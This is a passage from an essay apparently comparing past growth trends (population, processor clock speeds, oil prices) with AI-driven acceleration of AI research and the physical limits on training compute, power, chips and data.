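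China and India also used force. China's fertility dropped from almost six children per woman in 1970 to under three in 1979, before the one-child policy took full effect, but the earlier campaign for later marriage and smaller families was coercive in places too. Between 1970 and 1990, fertility fell without comparable coercion in Thailand, from more than five to about two, and in South Korea, from 4.5 to 1.6. So China would probably have reached low fertility anyway, perhaps some years later.

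China's reversal of the policy has since provided a rough test of this. If the one-child rule had still been holding births down, they should have recovered once it ended. China allowed all couples two children from 2016 and three from 2021, and now encourages births, yet its fertility is only about 1.1 children per woman.

India's government sterilised about eight million people in 1976–77, many of them by force, and lost the next election. The number of sterilisations then fell sharply, but fertility kept falling slowly. The state of Kerala, where women were unusually well educated, reached replacement level around 1990, long before India as a whole.

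This evidence suggests that the decline happened mainly because parents responded to changing conditions by having fewer children. Governments contributed a great deal by providing clinics and schools, but mostly for reasons other than limiting population, and their policies to limit population mainly affected the speed of the decline. Parents could see for themselves that children were surviving, what schooling cost, and what it could earn. They also bore most of the costs of another child, so they had their own reasons to respond and did not need to wait for an agreement with anyone else.

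The delay between falling deaths and falling births was about a century in much of Europe and often only two or three decades in Asia. At the peak growth rate, population doubled in about 35 years, so even the shorter delay allowed it to grow a great deal. Parents replaced larger families mainly with better-educated ones, and this did not restart population growth.

### Whether resources ran out

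Deaths kept falling, food production per person rose, and fertility fell furthest in rich countries. If food or land had limited population growth, deaths should have risen, or at least stopped falling, and births should have declined first among people who could not feed their children. Zaccone and Trachenko conclude that the Earth's carrying capacity has not influenced population growth since at least the industrial revolution.

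They also calculate that world population could halve by 2064, but only if a global crisis suddenly caused carrying capacity to limit the population. The calculation assumes a capacity of two billion people, about a quarter of the present population. The result depends mostly on that assumption, because a population far above its capacity must shrink in such a model.

Scarce resources may still limit population in the future. *Watching Population Bomb* argues that fossil fuels support much of today's population through industrial farming, and that the population will fall as the fuels run down. It notes that most runs of the model in *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on resource depletion, showed population peaking around the middle of this century. A peak near that date would not necessarily support the model, because births are already falling for other reasons. Expensive housing is a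 more plausible way for scarcity to affect births today, though it works through parents' decisions and is hard to separate from their other reasons for having fewer children.

### Projections that expected births to stop falling

The UN has often assumed that falling birth rates were about to level off. *Watching Population Bomb* shows that in the UN's 2022 projections, fertility in nearly every region departs from its recent trend in 2020 and moves towards about 1.7 births per woman in the long run. The UN therefore projected that the world's population would peak at 10.43 billion in 2086. In 2017 it had expected the population to reach 11.2 billion in 2100 and still be growing.

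This resembles the IEA's solar forecasts, which also started from the latest data and assumed the trend would flatten. The UN had some grounds for its assumption, because birth rates recovered slightly in several European countries in the 2000s. Its errors have gone in both directions. In 2002 it projected 8.9 billion people for 2050, and by 2015 it had raised this to 9.7 billion, partly because births in parts of Africa fell more slowly than expected.

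Extending the recent decline in the growth rate gives a much earlier and lower peak than the UN projects. *Watching Population Bomb* fits a straight line to growth rates from 2017 to 2019 and gets a peak of 8.8 billion in 2042. A curve fitted to the data from 2009 onwards gives 8.5 billion in 2033. Neither fit seems safe to use in place of the UN's projection, because the decline had already paused once, for about a decade after 2005. If fertility does not stabilise soon, the peak seems likely to be somewhat earlier and lower than the UN projects.

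### The loop between people and ideas

The economist Michael Kremer's 1993 paper on population and technology since one million BC gives the standard explanation of the hyperbola. Suppose that every person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, and that everyone can copy an invention. Technology, A, then improves at a percentage rate proportional to the population:

dA/dt = gNA, where g is a constant.

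Suppose also that people have more children whenever food is plentiful, until income falls back to subsistence level. Population then rises in proportion to technology, so N can replace A in the equation. The result, dN/dt = gN², is hyperbolic growth. Doubling the population doubles the growth rate because there are twice as many inventors, and their inventions are as useful to a large population as to a small one.

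Kremer tested this on regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. The theory predicts that regions with more people would make faster technological progress. By about 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology and the densest population, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. This order fits the theory, but there are very few cases, and the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

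Yakovenko derives a similar equation from two quantities that speed each other up, population and the accumulated achievements of civilisation. But the population data don't follow a single hyperbola. Growth was roughly exponential from 10,000 to 3000 BC, then sped up gradually, and the annual increase in population roughly quadrupled around 1700. Yakovenko attributes the change around 1700 to fossil fuels. If that is right, the feedback between population and achievements depended on a new source of energy as well as more inventors.

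The loop broke when higher incomes stopped leading people to have more children. Inventions still raised incomes, and a larger population could still produce more inventions. World output has kept growing since the 1960s, helped by a rise in the share of people who do research. That rise has not been enough to restore hyperbolic growth, and it cannot continue forever.

### Turning income into researchers

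AI could reconnect income to research without people having more children. A company that earns more can buy more chips, run more copies of its models, and use them to improve the next model. The better model brings in more money, which pays for more chips. Raising and educating a human researcher takes about 25 years, while a company with a spare chip can start another copy of a model within minutes.

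This argument requires AI to do all of the research, or at least enough that people do not become the bottleneck. Opinions differ about how close that is. *When AI Builds AI*, by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes one camp that expects fully automated AI research and another that considers current uses a mundane extension of existing software. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the US think tank IFP, finds empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but how much this will speed up AI development is less well understood.

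The link from income to chips is certainly active. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that revenue at the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In 2026 it has grown at a rate equivalent to 8-fold a year. A loop of this kind should produce a rising growth rate, but a simpler explanation is that Anthropic is becoming a larger part of the total. Todd notes that OpenAI has been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the combined rate would rise even if neither company accelerated.

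The acceleration is also much weaker than a hyperbola would require. Revenue grew about 15-fold over 2024 and 2025, so on a hyperbola, the growth rate would have risen about 15-fold too. The continuously compounded growth rate did not quite double.

The mechanism that ended the population loop has no close counterpart in AI research. Parents stopped having children when another child would have cost more than they wanted to spend. An AI company expects to profit from adding another AI system that does research, and its competitors will gain on it if it holds back. It would have a private reason to stop only if the extra research earned less than it cost.

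### How much AI research AI does

OpenAI measures both how much its staff use AI agents and how often the agents succeed. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, agents ran for fewer hours than people worked. An hour of an agent's running time may achieve far more or far less than an hour of a person's work, so the ratio does not mean that agents do three-quarters of the research.

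Success rates are more informative. In October, coding agents working without human help completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegated. If they gave the agents harder work as the models improved, the agents' ability rose more than their success rates did.

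OpenAI says it has met its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the company's research priorities, and planning makes up only a tiny part of what agents write.

Anthropic's figures show a similar division of labour. According to the website Globaia, the company divided the work of making its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate its own part in each. The share of work that Claude led, with a person approving the result, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. No part of the work was fully automatic. Self-rating is a weakness, but Claude gave exactly the same rating as staff in 59% of cases, whereas pairs of staff members gave each other's exact rating in only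 35%.

The remaining work may be the hardest to hand over to AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue. The share of work that AI leads could therefore rise quickly and then slow well before 100%. This would not necessarily limit the pace of research if a few people could set goals for a very large number of agents.

### Whether it has sped up progress

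METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled. Unlike shares of work and success rates, this estimate shows how much faster the models are improving, but it covers only Anthropic and well-specified tasks. Globaia gives the underlying trend. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since, an acceleration of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

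METR's rough guess is that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Lorica (2026) writes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025.

Lorica reports that the main estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 if the trend includes other companies' models. The 1.4 figure would be more accurate if Anthropic was behind its competitors in 2025 and spent part of 2026 catching up. It would be too low if the other companies had tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks.

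Mowshowitz says the models Anthropic has released could also be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos, whose release Anthropic restricted in April 2026, and no other change in pace. That reading is hard to defend when the company's unreleased models are included, but outsiders can't examine those models. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

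### Harder ideas and the need for experiments

Even a very large increase in research labour may produce only a modest increase in progress, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas and tend to find the easiest improvements first. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses both points to estimate how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if overall progress has doubled.

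Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better methods. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, and Cotra assumes two to three times. The next step is a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally:

rate of improvement in methods = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Sustaining the faster pace takes still more, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra's final estimate is about ten times the labour, though it is very uncertain. Anthropic staff informally reported that AI made them about twelve times as productive. The agreement between these two figures is weak support, because people can badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In a trial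 that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller effect. The median researcher would give up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its headcount to keep the best coding agents, EconoTimes reports. In Cotra's model, losing 30% of compute reduces the rate of improvement by 16%, and losing 40% of labour reduces it by 23%. If the agents are worth about as much as the resources researchers would trade for them, they make methods improve only about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. The question was hypothetical, and researchers may have compared the best agents with slightly worse ones instead of with none. Still, the survey result is hard to reconcile with a tenfold increase in labour unless AI helps Anthropic far more than it helps OpenAI.

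Whether any speed-up feeds on itself depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. A simple version of the models economists use is:

growth rate of A = c × Lᵃ / Aᵇ

Here A is the quality of AI methods, L is research labour (human and AI), and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra labour helps, and b measures how fast further improvements get harder. If L grows only as fast as companies can hire people, A settles into steady exponential growth. If AI supplies most of the labour, and L rises in proportion to A, the growth rate becomes c × Aᵃ⁻ᵇ. As A increases, this rate rises if a is larger than b and falls if a is smaller.

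In Kremer's population model, a is 1 and b is zero, so every extra inventor helps equally and ideas never get harder to find. Cotra's assumption about experiments sets a at one half, so a much smaller b is enough to make the loop fade. Faster growth in computing power would raise the rate again by allowing more experiments and more AI researchers. OpenAI reports that each of its researchers is running more experiments than before, but also that its available compute has grown significantly since 2025, so we can't tell from the increase how much the agents contributed.

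METR saw no clear bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, though it said its view had changed several times during the investigation. The measurements so far fit a one-time jump in the pace of progress about as well as a feedback loop, in which each gain speeds up the next. Globaia reports that in a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, 2027 brings about two years' worth of progress at the old rate if Anthropic's pace stays at about twice that rate. With a feedback loop, it brings four or five years' worth.

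## Processor clock speeds, and the physical limits on AI computing

AI systems that do research need chips and electricity, so physical limits could slow the loop between AI and AI research even if every company wanted it to continue. Computing has met such a limit before. During the 1990s, the clock speed of microprocessors, the number of cycles they complete per second, doubled about every two years. In the mid-2000s it stalled at just under 4 gigahertz (GHz, or billions of cycles per second), and the fastest desktop processors now reach only about 6 GHz. Total computing power still kept growing because engineers used many processors in parallel.

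### Dennard's rule

For decades, making a transistor smaller also made it faster and cut its power use. Robert Dennard of IBM and five colleagues explained why in a 1974 paper, which forms an appendix to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011). A transistor is an electrical switch. Each time it switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance, C, and the energy this takes is proportional to C times the square of the supply voltage, V. At a frequency of f, the power is:

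power = C × V² × f

Now divide the transistor's dimensions and its voltage by the same factor, κ. Capacitance falls to C/κ. The smaller transistor also switches faster, so the frequency can rise to κf. The power becomes:

(C/κ) × (V/κ)² × κf = CV²f / κ²

If a transistor's length and width shrink by a factor of κ and its power falls by κ², its power per unit of area stays the same. In each generation of chip manufacturing, κ was about 1.4, so chipmakers could fit twice as many transistors into the same area and run them 1.4 times as fast without making the chip hotter.

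The rule fails if the voltage stays fixed. Power per transistor is then (C/κ) × V² × κf, the same as before the shrink, but each transistor takes up half the area. Power per unit of area therefore rises by a factor of κ², doubling every generation. Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006) projected a fourfold increase over two generations at a fixed voltage in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*.

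### Why voltages stopped falling

A fast chip's supply voltage has to stay well above the threshold voltage, at which its transistors switch on. Below the threshold a transistor should carry no current, but heat gives a few electrons enough energy to get through. This leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls:

leakage ∝ e^(−Vₜ / (n × kT/q))

Here Vₜ is the threshold voltage, and n is a little above 1 and depends on the design. kT/q is the thermal voltage, a measure of an electron's heat energy (k is Boltzmann's constant, T the absolute temperature and q the electron's charge). It is about 0.026 volts at room temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it.

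Lowering a transistor's threshold voltage by 0.1 volts in a hot chip raises leakage about tenfold, according to Dennard and colleagues' figures, so lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 volts would raise leakage about a hundredfold. Transistors leak current even when they are doing no work.

Dennard had noted the problem in 1974, but leakage was then too small to matter much. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that supply voltages fell from 5 volts in the mid-1990s to about 1.3 volts in the early 2000s, and then almost stopped falling. By then leakage had become a large part of a chip's power use. Lowering the threshold voltage further would have increased leakage power by more than the lower supply voltage saved.

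### How designers used up the margin

Heat had also been a problem in the early 1980s. Chips then used a type of circuit called nMOS, and the last large nMOS chips gave off more than 10 watts. Manufacturers switched to CMOS, which cut power use roughly tenfold. Horowitz and colleagues note that the saving was large enough that manufacturers could keep the supply voltage at 5 volts through four generations of shrinking transistors.

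From the mid-1990s, voltages fell roughly in step with transistor size, which by Dennard's rule should have kept power density about constant, but it rose 30-fold. Horowitz and colleagues attribute this mainly to changes designers made to increase speed, such as deeper pipelines, which split each instruction into more, shorter steps so that the clock can run faster.

We can only roughly estimate how much of the increase came from clock speed alone. Frequency doubled every generation, instead of rising 1.4× as Dennard's rule predicts. Over the four generations, the excess compounds to about fourfold. *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (Gelsinger, 2001) gives a similar figure for the 1990s. Clock speeds rose about 50-fold in that decade, 13-fold through better manufacturing and fourfold through new designs. If the excess clock speed accounts for a factor of about four, the other things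 designers did to gain performance account for the remaining factor of seven or eight.

This margin could have lasted much longer. At a fixed voltage, power density doubles every generation, so a 30-fold increase takes about five generations of shrinking, or roughly ten years. Voltages were bound to stop falling because of physical limits, but chips were already hot by then because chipmakers had raced to raise clock speeds.

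### The cancellation of Tejas

Intel anticipated the problem. Gelsinger, who later became the company's chief executive, gave the 2001 paper as a conference speech. He extended existing trends to 2008 and found that processors would need far too much power for any practical use, so "business as usual" would not work. His proposed remedies included putting several processors on one chip.

The same speech predicted that processors would run at 20 to 30 GHz by 2010. Two years later, Intel still expected 10 to 20 GHz by the end of the decade (LaPedus, 2003, *Intel unveils 'building blocks' for 10-GHz processors*). The company was also warning that chips with conventional transistors might one day give off as much heat as a nuclear plant or the surface of the sun. The forecast may have seemed reasonable because an earlier one had been too low. In 1989 Intel had predicted 250 MHz for 2000, and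 the Pentium 4 reached six times that.

Intel planned Tejas as the successor to Prescott, the hot-running Pentium 4 of early 2004, and intended it to reach at least 7 GHz. According to TechSpot, an early sample reportedly had a power rating of 150 watts at only 2.8 GHz, compared with about 84 watts for Prescott at the same speed. If power rose in proportion to frequency, Tejas would need 375 watts at 7 GHz. Leakage does not rise with frequency, which would reduce that figure, but higher speeds usually need higher voltage, which would increase it. CRN's *Intel Clears Up Post-Tejas Confusion* gives a lower estimate of the chip's power, around 100 watts.

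Intel cancelled Tejas in May 2004. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* reported that the company brought forward its dual-core chips, which have two processors on one piece of silicon, by 12 to 18 months. The Register (2004) suspected that Prescott's heat had persuaded Intel. According to IT World Canada, an Intel spokesman denied that engineering difficulties played any part and said dual-core chips made more business sense. Both explanations could be true. Intel may have been able to manufacture Tejas, but few customers would have wanted it if two slower processors did more work for the same power.

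The warning signal was heat, which engineers could measure and project years ahead. Intel had good reason to respond without outside pressure, because it would have had to sell the overheating chips. Its response still took a little over three years from Gelsinger's speech, enough time for clock speeds to double once or twice on the old trend. The change was fairly painless because a substitute was nearly ready.

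### Parallel chips as the substitute

Two slow processors can use less power than one fast one because slower processors can run at a lower voltage, and power depends on the square of the voltage. If halving the clock speed allows the voltage to drop by 30%, two half-speed processors can do the work of one full-speed processor with 2 × ½ × 0.7² = 0.49 times the power. The last increments of speed take especially large amounts of energy. In one circuit that Horowitz and colleagues analysed, a small gain in speed took about 60 times as much energy at 1 volt as at 0.55 volts.

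Adding processors speeds up a program only if its work can be divided. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, no number of processors can make the program more than ten times as fast. Word processors and web browsers gained little from extra processors, while graphics and neural networks gained a great deal. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large matrices, and thousands of small circuits can share that work.

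Transistor counts therefore kept growing after clock speeds stopped. The first Pentium 4 had 42 million transistors and ran at 1.5 GHz. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, has 80 billion and runs at 1.83 GHz (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*). The H100 has about 1,900 times as many transistors but only 1.2 times the clock speed. Gelsinger had also predicted that chips in 2010 would have a billion transistors and perform a trillion operations per second. Chips met both targets on time, at most about a seventh of the clock speed he had predicted.

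The substitute did not improve energy efficiency as quickly as the original had. The amount of computing done per joule doubled every 1.57 years between 1950 and 2000, but has doubled only every 2.6 years since, according to EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI. Had the earlier rate continued until 2025, chips would have been about 80 times as efficient as they were, and a training run that draws 150 megawatts (MW) would have needed about 2 MW. The end of Dennard scaling is one reason that AI developers now need so much electricity.

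### Five limits on the largest training run

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in 2024, estimates the largest training run that would be feasible by 2030. It considers four possible limits separately. The table gives its ranges in FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) and as multiples of GPT-4's training compute, which was about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

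| Limit | Largest feasible run in 2030 (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chip manufacturing | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000 |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Communication delay | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI concluded that the four limits together would probably allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, enough for growth of 4× a year to continue until 2030. It expected power to become the tightest limit, followed by chips. For a fifth limit, the length of a run, it assumed two to nine months.

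Growth has since been faster than that, at 5× a year according to Epoch AI's latest figure. xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and growth at that rate would reach 2 × 10²⁹ around the end of 2028. The industry would then meet these limits about a year earlier than the forecast implied.

### Electric power

Power demand grows more slowly than training compute because chips become more efficient and because a longer run spreads the work over more time:

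growth in power = growth in compute / (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

Compute is growing 4× a year, but efficiency is improving 1.4× a year and runs are getting 1.26× longer, so the power a run needs grows about 2.3× a year. EPRI estimated that the largest runs in 2025 drew 100 to 150 megawatts, and projected 1 to 2 gigawatts (GW) by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030. For comparison, the largest power station in the United States has a capacity of 6.8 GW. The projection describes what developers would want on current trends, and Epoch AI cautions that it does not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much power.

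The power a training run needs depends heavily on how long the run lasts. In its 2024 forecast, Epoch AI estimated that a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP run would need 6 GW, assuming runs became three times as long. If they stay the same length, the same calculation gives about 17 GW. If compute grows 5× a year and runs don't get longer, power has to grow 3.6× a year, well above the 2.9× at the top of EPRI's range.

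So far, supply has kept up. The largest AI data centres were approaching a gigawatt in November 2026, and Epoch AI finds that companies can build a gigawatt site in about two years. This is consistent with EPRI's projection for 2028, although a data centre may not devote all its power to one training run.

Developers would probably have to split a training run between sites if it needed more than a few gigawatts. Google has already trained models across several data centres. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis assumed that US data centres could together provide 2 to 45 GW for one run, and found that links between sites would be a smaller problem than electricity supply. It also estimated that supplying the power would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. Anyone who could afford the chips could probably afford that too. Grid connections and transmission lines are harder to speed up by spending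 more, which is why some developers generate their own electricity on site.

### Chip manufacturing

In 2024 the main obstacles to making more AI chips were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processors. The factories that make the processors had plenty of capacity. Epoch AI estimated that two million H100s would take only about 5% of a year's capacity on their manufacturing process.

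Epoch AI expected the number of AI chips to grow by 30 to 100% a year and chip speed to rise by 44% a year, which would make the total computing power of new chips grow 1.9× to 2.9× a year. Since 2024 it has grown 2.5× a year, in the upper half of that range. Training compute has grown faster, at 5× a year.

The difference cannot last, because it doubles the largest run's share of the world's AI computing power every year. If that share were 5% now, it would reach 80% in four years, and after 4.3 years the largest run would need every AI chip in the world. Training compute could then grow only as fast as the world's stock of chips.

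The 5% is an illustration, but probably close to the true figure. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, put the share at about 2.5%. Doubling every year would have brought it to about 6% by now. The calculation assumes the stock grows at the same rate as sales, as it roughly does when sales grow steadily for several years.

Long before a run needed every chip, its developer would have to outbid all its competitors and stop serving its own customers. Epoch AI's 2024 forecast assumed that one run could use 16% to 40% of the stock, with a central estimate of 26%. Starting from 2.5% in September 2025, the share would pass 16% in mid-2028, 26% in early 2029 and 40% in late 2029.

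Unless chip production speeds up, growth in training compute would then have to slow from 5× a year to about 2.5×. Training compute would still double every nine months. This seems to me the most predictable slowdown among the five limits, because it follows from two measured growth rates and doesn't depend on a new obstacle. EPRI also considers the slowdown a question of when.

### Training data

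Language models learn from text divided into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule for using compute efficiently, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token. With D tokens, the model has D/20 parameters, so:

training compute = 6 × (D/20) × D = 0.3 × D²

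Epoch AI estimates that the web contains roughly 500 trillion tokens of distinct text. By the formula, training on all of it would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 4,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Because compute rises with the square of the data, it can grow 5× a year while data grows only 2.2×. Images and video could roughly triple the supply of data, which would allow training runs about ten times as large, though nobody knows how much video helps a model reason.

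*AI in 2030* found that developers could use up all public human-written text before 2030. It concluded that this was unlikely to stop the growth of training compute, because models can generate their own training data. To train its reasoning model R1, the Chinese company DeepSeek started with tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems with checkable answers. The model then produced trillions of tokens while attempting them.

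Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that generating enough good synthetic data for a model could take about as much compute as training it, which would double the total compute needed. That doubling is equivalent to about five months of growth at the current rate. Data quality is a more serious concern, because in subjects where a computer cannot check the answers, a model's errors may go back into the training data. This is another reason to expect slower progress in those subjects.

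Training compute was still growing 5× a year in November 2026, so a shortage of data has not yet slowed it. It is harder to tell from outside the companies whether models learn as much per operation from the newer data as they did from human text.

### Communication delay

Parallel computing also has a limit, because some steps have to happen in order. Developers train a model on one batch of data at a time and adjust its parameters after each batch, so a batch cannot begin until the previous one has finished. Within a batch, the data has to pass through the model's layers one after another. Many chips can share the work of a layer, but they have to exchange results before the next layer starts.

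These exchanges take time, about 400 microseconds per layer in a very large cluster by Epoch AI's estimate. A model with 1,000 layers would therefore need at least 0.4 seconds per batch, and a nine-month run would have time for about 59 million batches. At 60 million tokens per batch, the model could train on 3.5 × 10¹⁵ tokens, which by the Chinchilla formula allows a run of about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Adding chips would not raise this limit, because the time is spent waiting for the exchanges to finish.

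In *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) modelled three-month training runs on H100 chips and found that problems begin earlier, at about 10²⁸ FLOP. Above that, chips spend more and more of their time waiting for data from other chips, although faster connections could postpone this to about 10³⁰ FLOP. At about 10³¹ FLOP, a three-month run becomes impossible at any level of efficiency.

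If the largest runs have grown 5× a year since Grok 3, they are now at about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, close to the point where the model predicts falling efficiency. But hardware has changed since 2024. Nvidia's newer systems join 72 chips with its fastest connections, while the H100 systems in these calculations joined 8. Training compute has kept growing, so any loss of efficiency has not been large enough to stop that growth.

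Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect better connections to allow training runs up to a hundred times as large. Beyond that size, developers would need larger batches, or models with fewer and wider layers. Larger batches eventually bring little benefit, because each extra example adds less to what the model learns from one adjustment. Nobody has established how far either change can go.

This limit is tighter now that clock speeds have stopped rising. Faster clocks would shorten each step in the sequence, whereas extra processors only allow more work within a step.

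### The length of a run

Developers could train larger models on the same chips by running them for longer, and they have done so. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs grew about 1.4× a year from 2020, and that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018.

A run can be too long, because a competitor that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose that these improvements together multiply what a dollar of computing can achieve at a continuous rate g per year. A run that must finish on a given date and lasts L years has to start L years earlier, with technology worse by a factor of e^(−gL). What it achieves is therefore proportional to:

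L × e^(−gL)

This is greatest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI estimated that methods improve 3× a year and chip performance per dollar improves 1.35× a year, so g is ln 3 + ln 1.35, or about 1.4. The best run length is therefore 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. If the trend since 2020 continued, frontier runs would reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

Training runs may have stopped getting longer well before that. *AI in 2030* cites reports that frontier runs had settled at around two months. A month earlier, EPRI had described runs of more than 100 days and expected them to lengthen by 10 to 20% a year. Companies seldom publish the length of their runs, so it is hard to say which account is more accurate. Developers may prefer short runs because they want to release models often and correct mistakes quickly.

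If the two-month figure is right, developers could multiply a run's compute by about four by extending it to 8.6 months, without more chips or power. That gain is smaller than one year of growth at 5×, and they can get it only once.

Faster research shortens the best length for a training run. If methods improved 9× a year, twice as fast on a logarithmic scale, g would rise to 2.5 and the best length would drop to just under five months. So if AI speeds up AI research, developers have less reason to make runs longer, and they need more chips and power to keep training compute growing.

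### Which limits are hard

No amount of spending can change the thermal voltage at a given temperature, but this limit ended only one way of making computers faster. Another way is to cool the chip, which lowers the thermal voltage to about a quarter of its room-temperature value in liquid nitrogen. Enthusiasts have run ordinary processors at more than 8 GHz with extreme cooling. Dennard and colleagues considered low-temperature chips in 2006, but the industry chose parallel chips instead, presumably because they were much cheaper.

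The same physics limits how efficient AI chips can become. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT × ln 2 of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. A practical transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times as much energy to hold a bit reliably, and charging the wires between transistors takes more still. Ho and colleagues estimate that chips of the present kind could become about 200 times as efficient as those of 2023.

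EPRI gives the range as 50 to 1,000 times. At 40% a year, chips would improve 50-fold in about 12 years and 200-fold in about 16, so this limit is unlikely to stop progress before the mid-2030s. Improvement could slow much earlier, as it did after 2000, though *AI in 2030* found no sign of that in AI chips.

The speed of light sets a minimum communication delay, but that minimum does not yet limit AI training. Epoch AI calculated that even a training run spread over data centres on an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre could reach 6 × 10³¹ FLOP in 300 days, if the delay between sites were the only constraint. Within a cluster, most of the delay comes from switches, software and the design of the model, all of which engineers can improve.

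Power and chip manufacturing limit how much the industry can build by a given date. More money and time would ease both limits, but training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so it can double almost five times while a company builds one gigawatt site. Data falls between these limits and a fixed one, because the supply of human text is finite but the value of synthetic substitutes varies by subject.

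Better methods are the most powerful substitute for more computing. EPRI cites an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. DeepSeek-V3, for example, matched a leading Meta model with about a tenth of the training compute, on roughly 3 MW of power. If methods keep improving 3× a year, a slowdown in the growth of training compute from 5× to 2.5× a year would reduce the combined rate of improvement from 15× to 7.5×. Progress in methods might slow too, because researchers need computing power to test them. In the past, companies have used these savings to train better models, without reducing their total use of chips.

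Developers can also spend more compute when a model answers a question, by letting it reason for longer or make several attempts. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that using ten times as much compute per answer can make up for about ten times less in training. This eases the limits on power at a single site and on communication delay, because chips in different places can answer different questions. It does not ease the shortage of chips, and developers pay for the extra compute every time someone uses the model, rather than once as with training.

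## Oil prices from 1973 to 1986, and the memory chip shortage

Most AI companies would first notice a shortage of chips or electricity as higher prices. The price of oil rose about fivefold between 1973 and 1980, and most forecasters expected it to keep rising. By mid-1986 it was back near its 1973 level, adjusted for inflation. The price of memory chips has risen almost as much in a single year, largely because AI data centres need so many of them.

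### Two price rises and a collapse

In late 1973, during a war with Israel, Arab members of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) cut their output, and the real price of oil more than tripled. It fell slightly from 1975 to 1978, then doubled in 1979–80 as the Iranian revolution and the Iran–Iraq war disrupted supply. *Lessons from the 1986 Oil Price Collapse* (Gately, 1986) reports that the real price fell by nearly 40% between 1981 and 1985, then by more than half in the first six months of 1986, to about $12 a barrel.

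OPEC had tried to hold the price up by producing less. Its output fell from 30 million barrels a day in 1979 to under 16 million in 1985, according to Deman's *The Oil Price Plunge*. Saudi Arabia, its largest producer, cut output from over 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to under 4 million. After the collapse, world oil use grew again, but the real price did not pass its 1981 peak until 2008.

### Forecasts that followed the price

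In March 1974 the economist Milton Friedman wrote that Arab producers could not keep the price of oil at $10 a barrel for long, even if they cut their output to zero. Much of the modelling of 1974 and 1975 also predicted that the new price would not last, because it assumed that consumers would cut back and other countries would produce more sooner than they did. In real terms, the price doubled before it fell below $10 in 1986.

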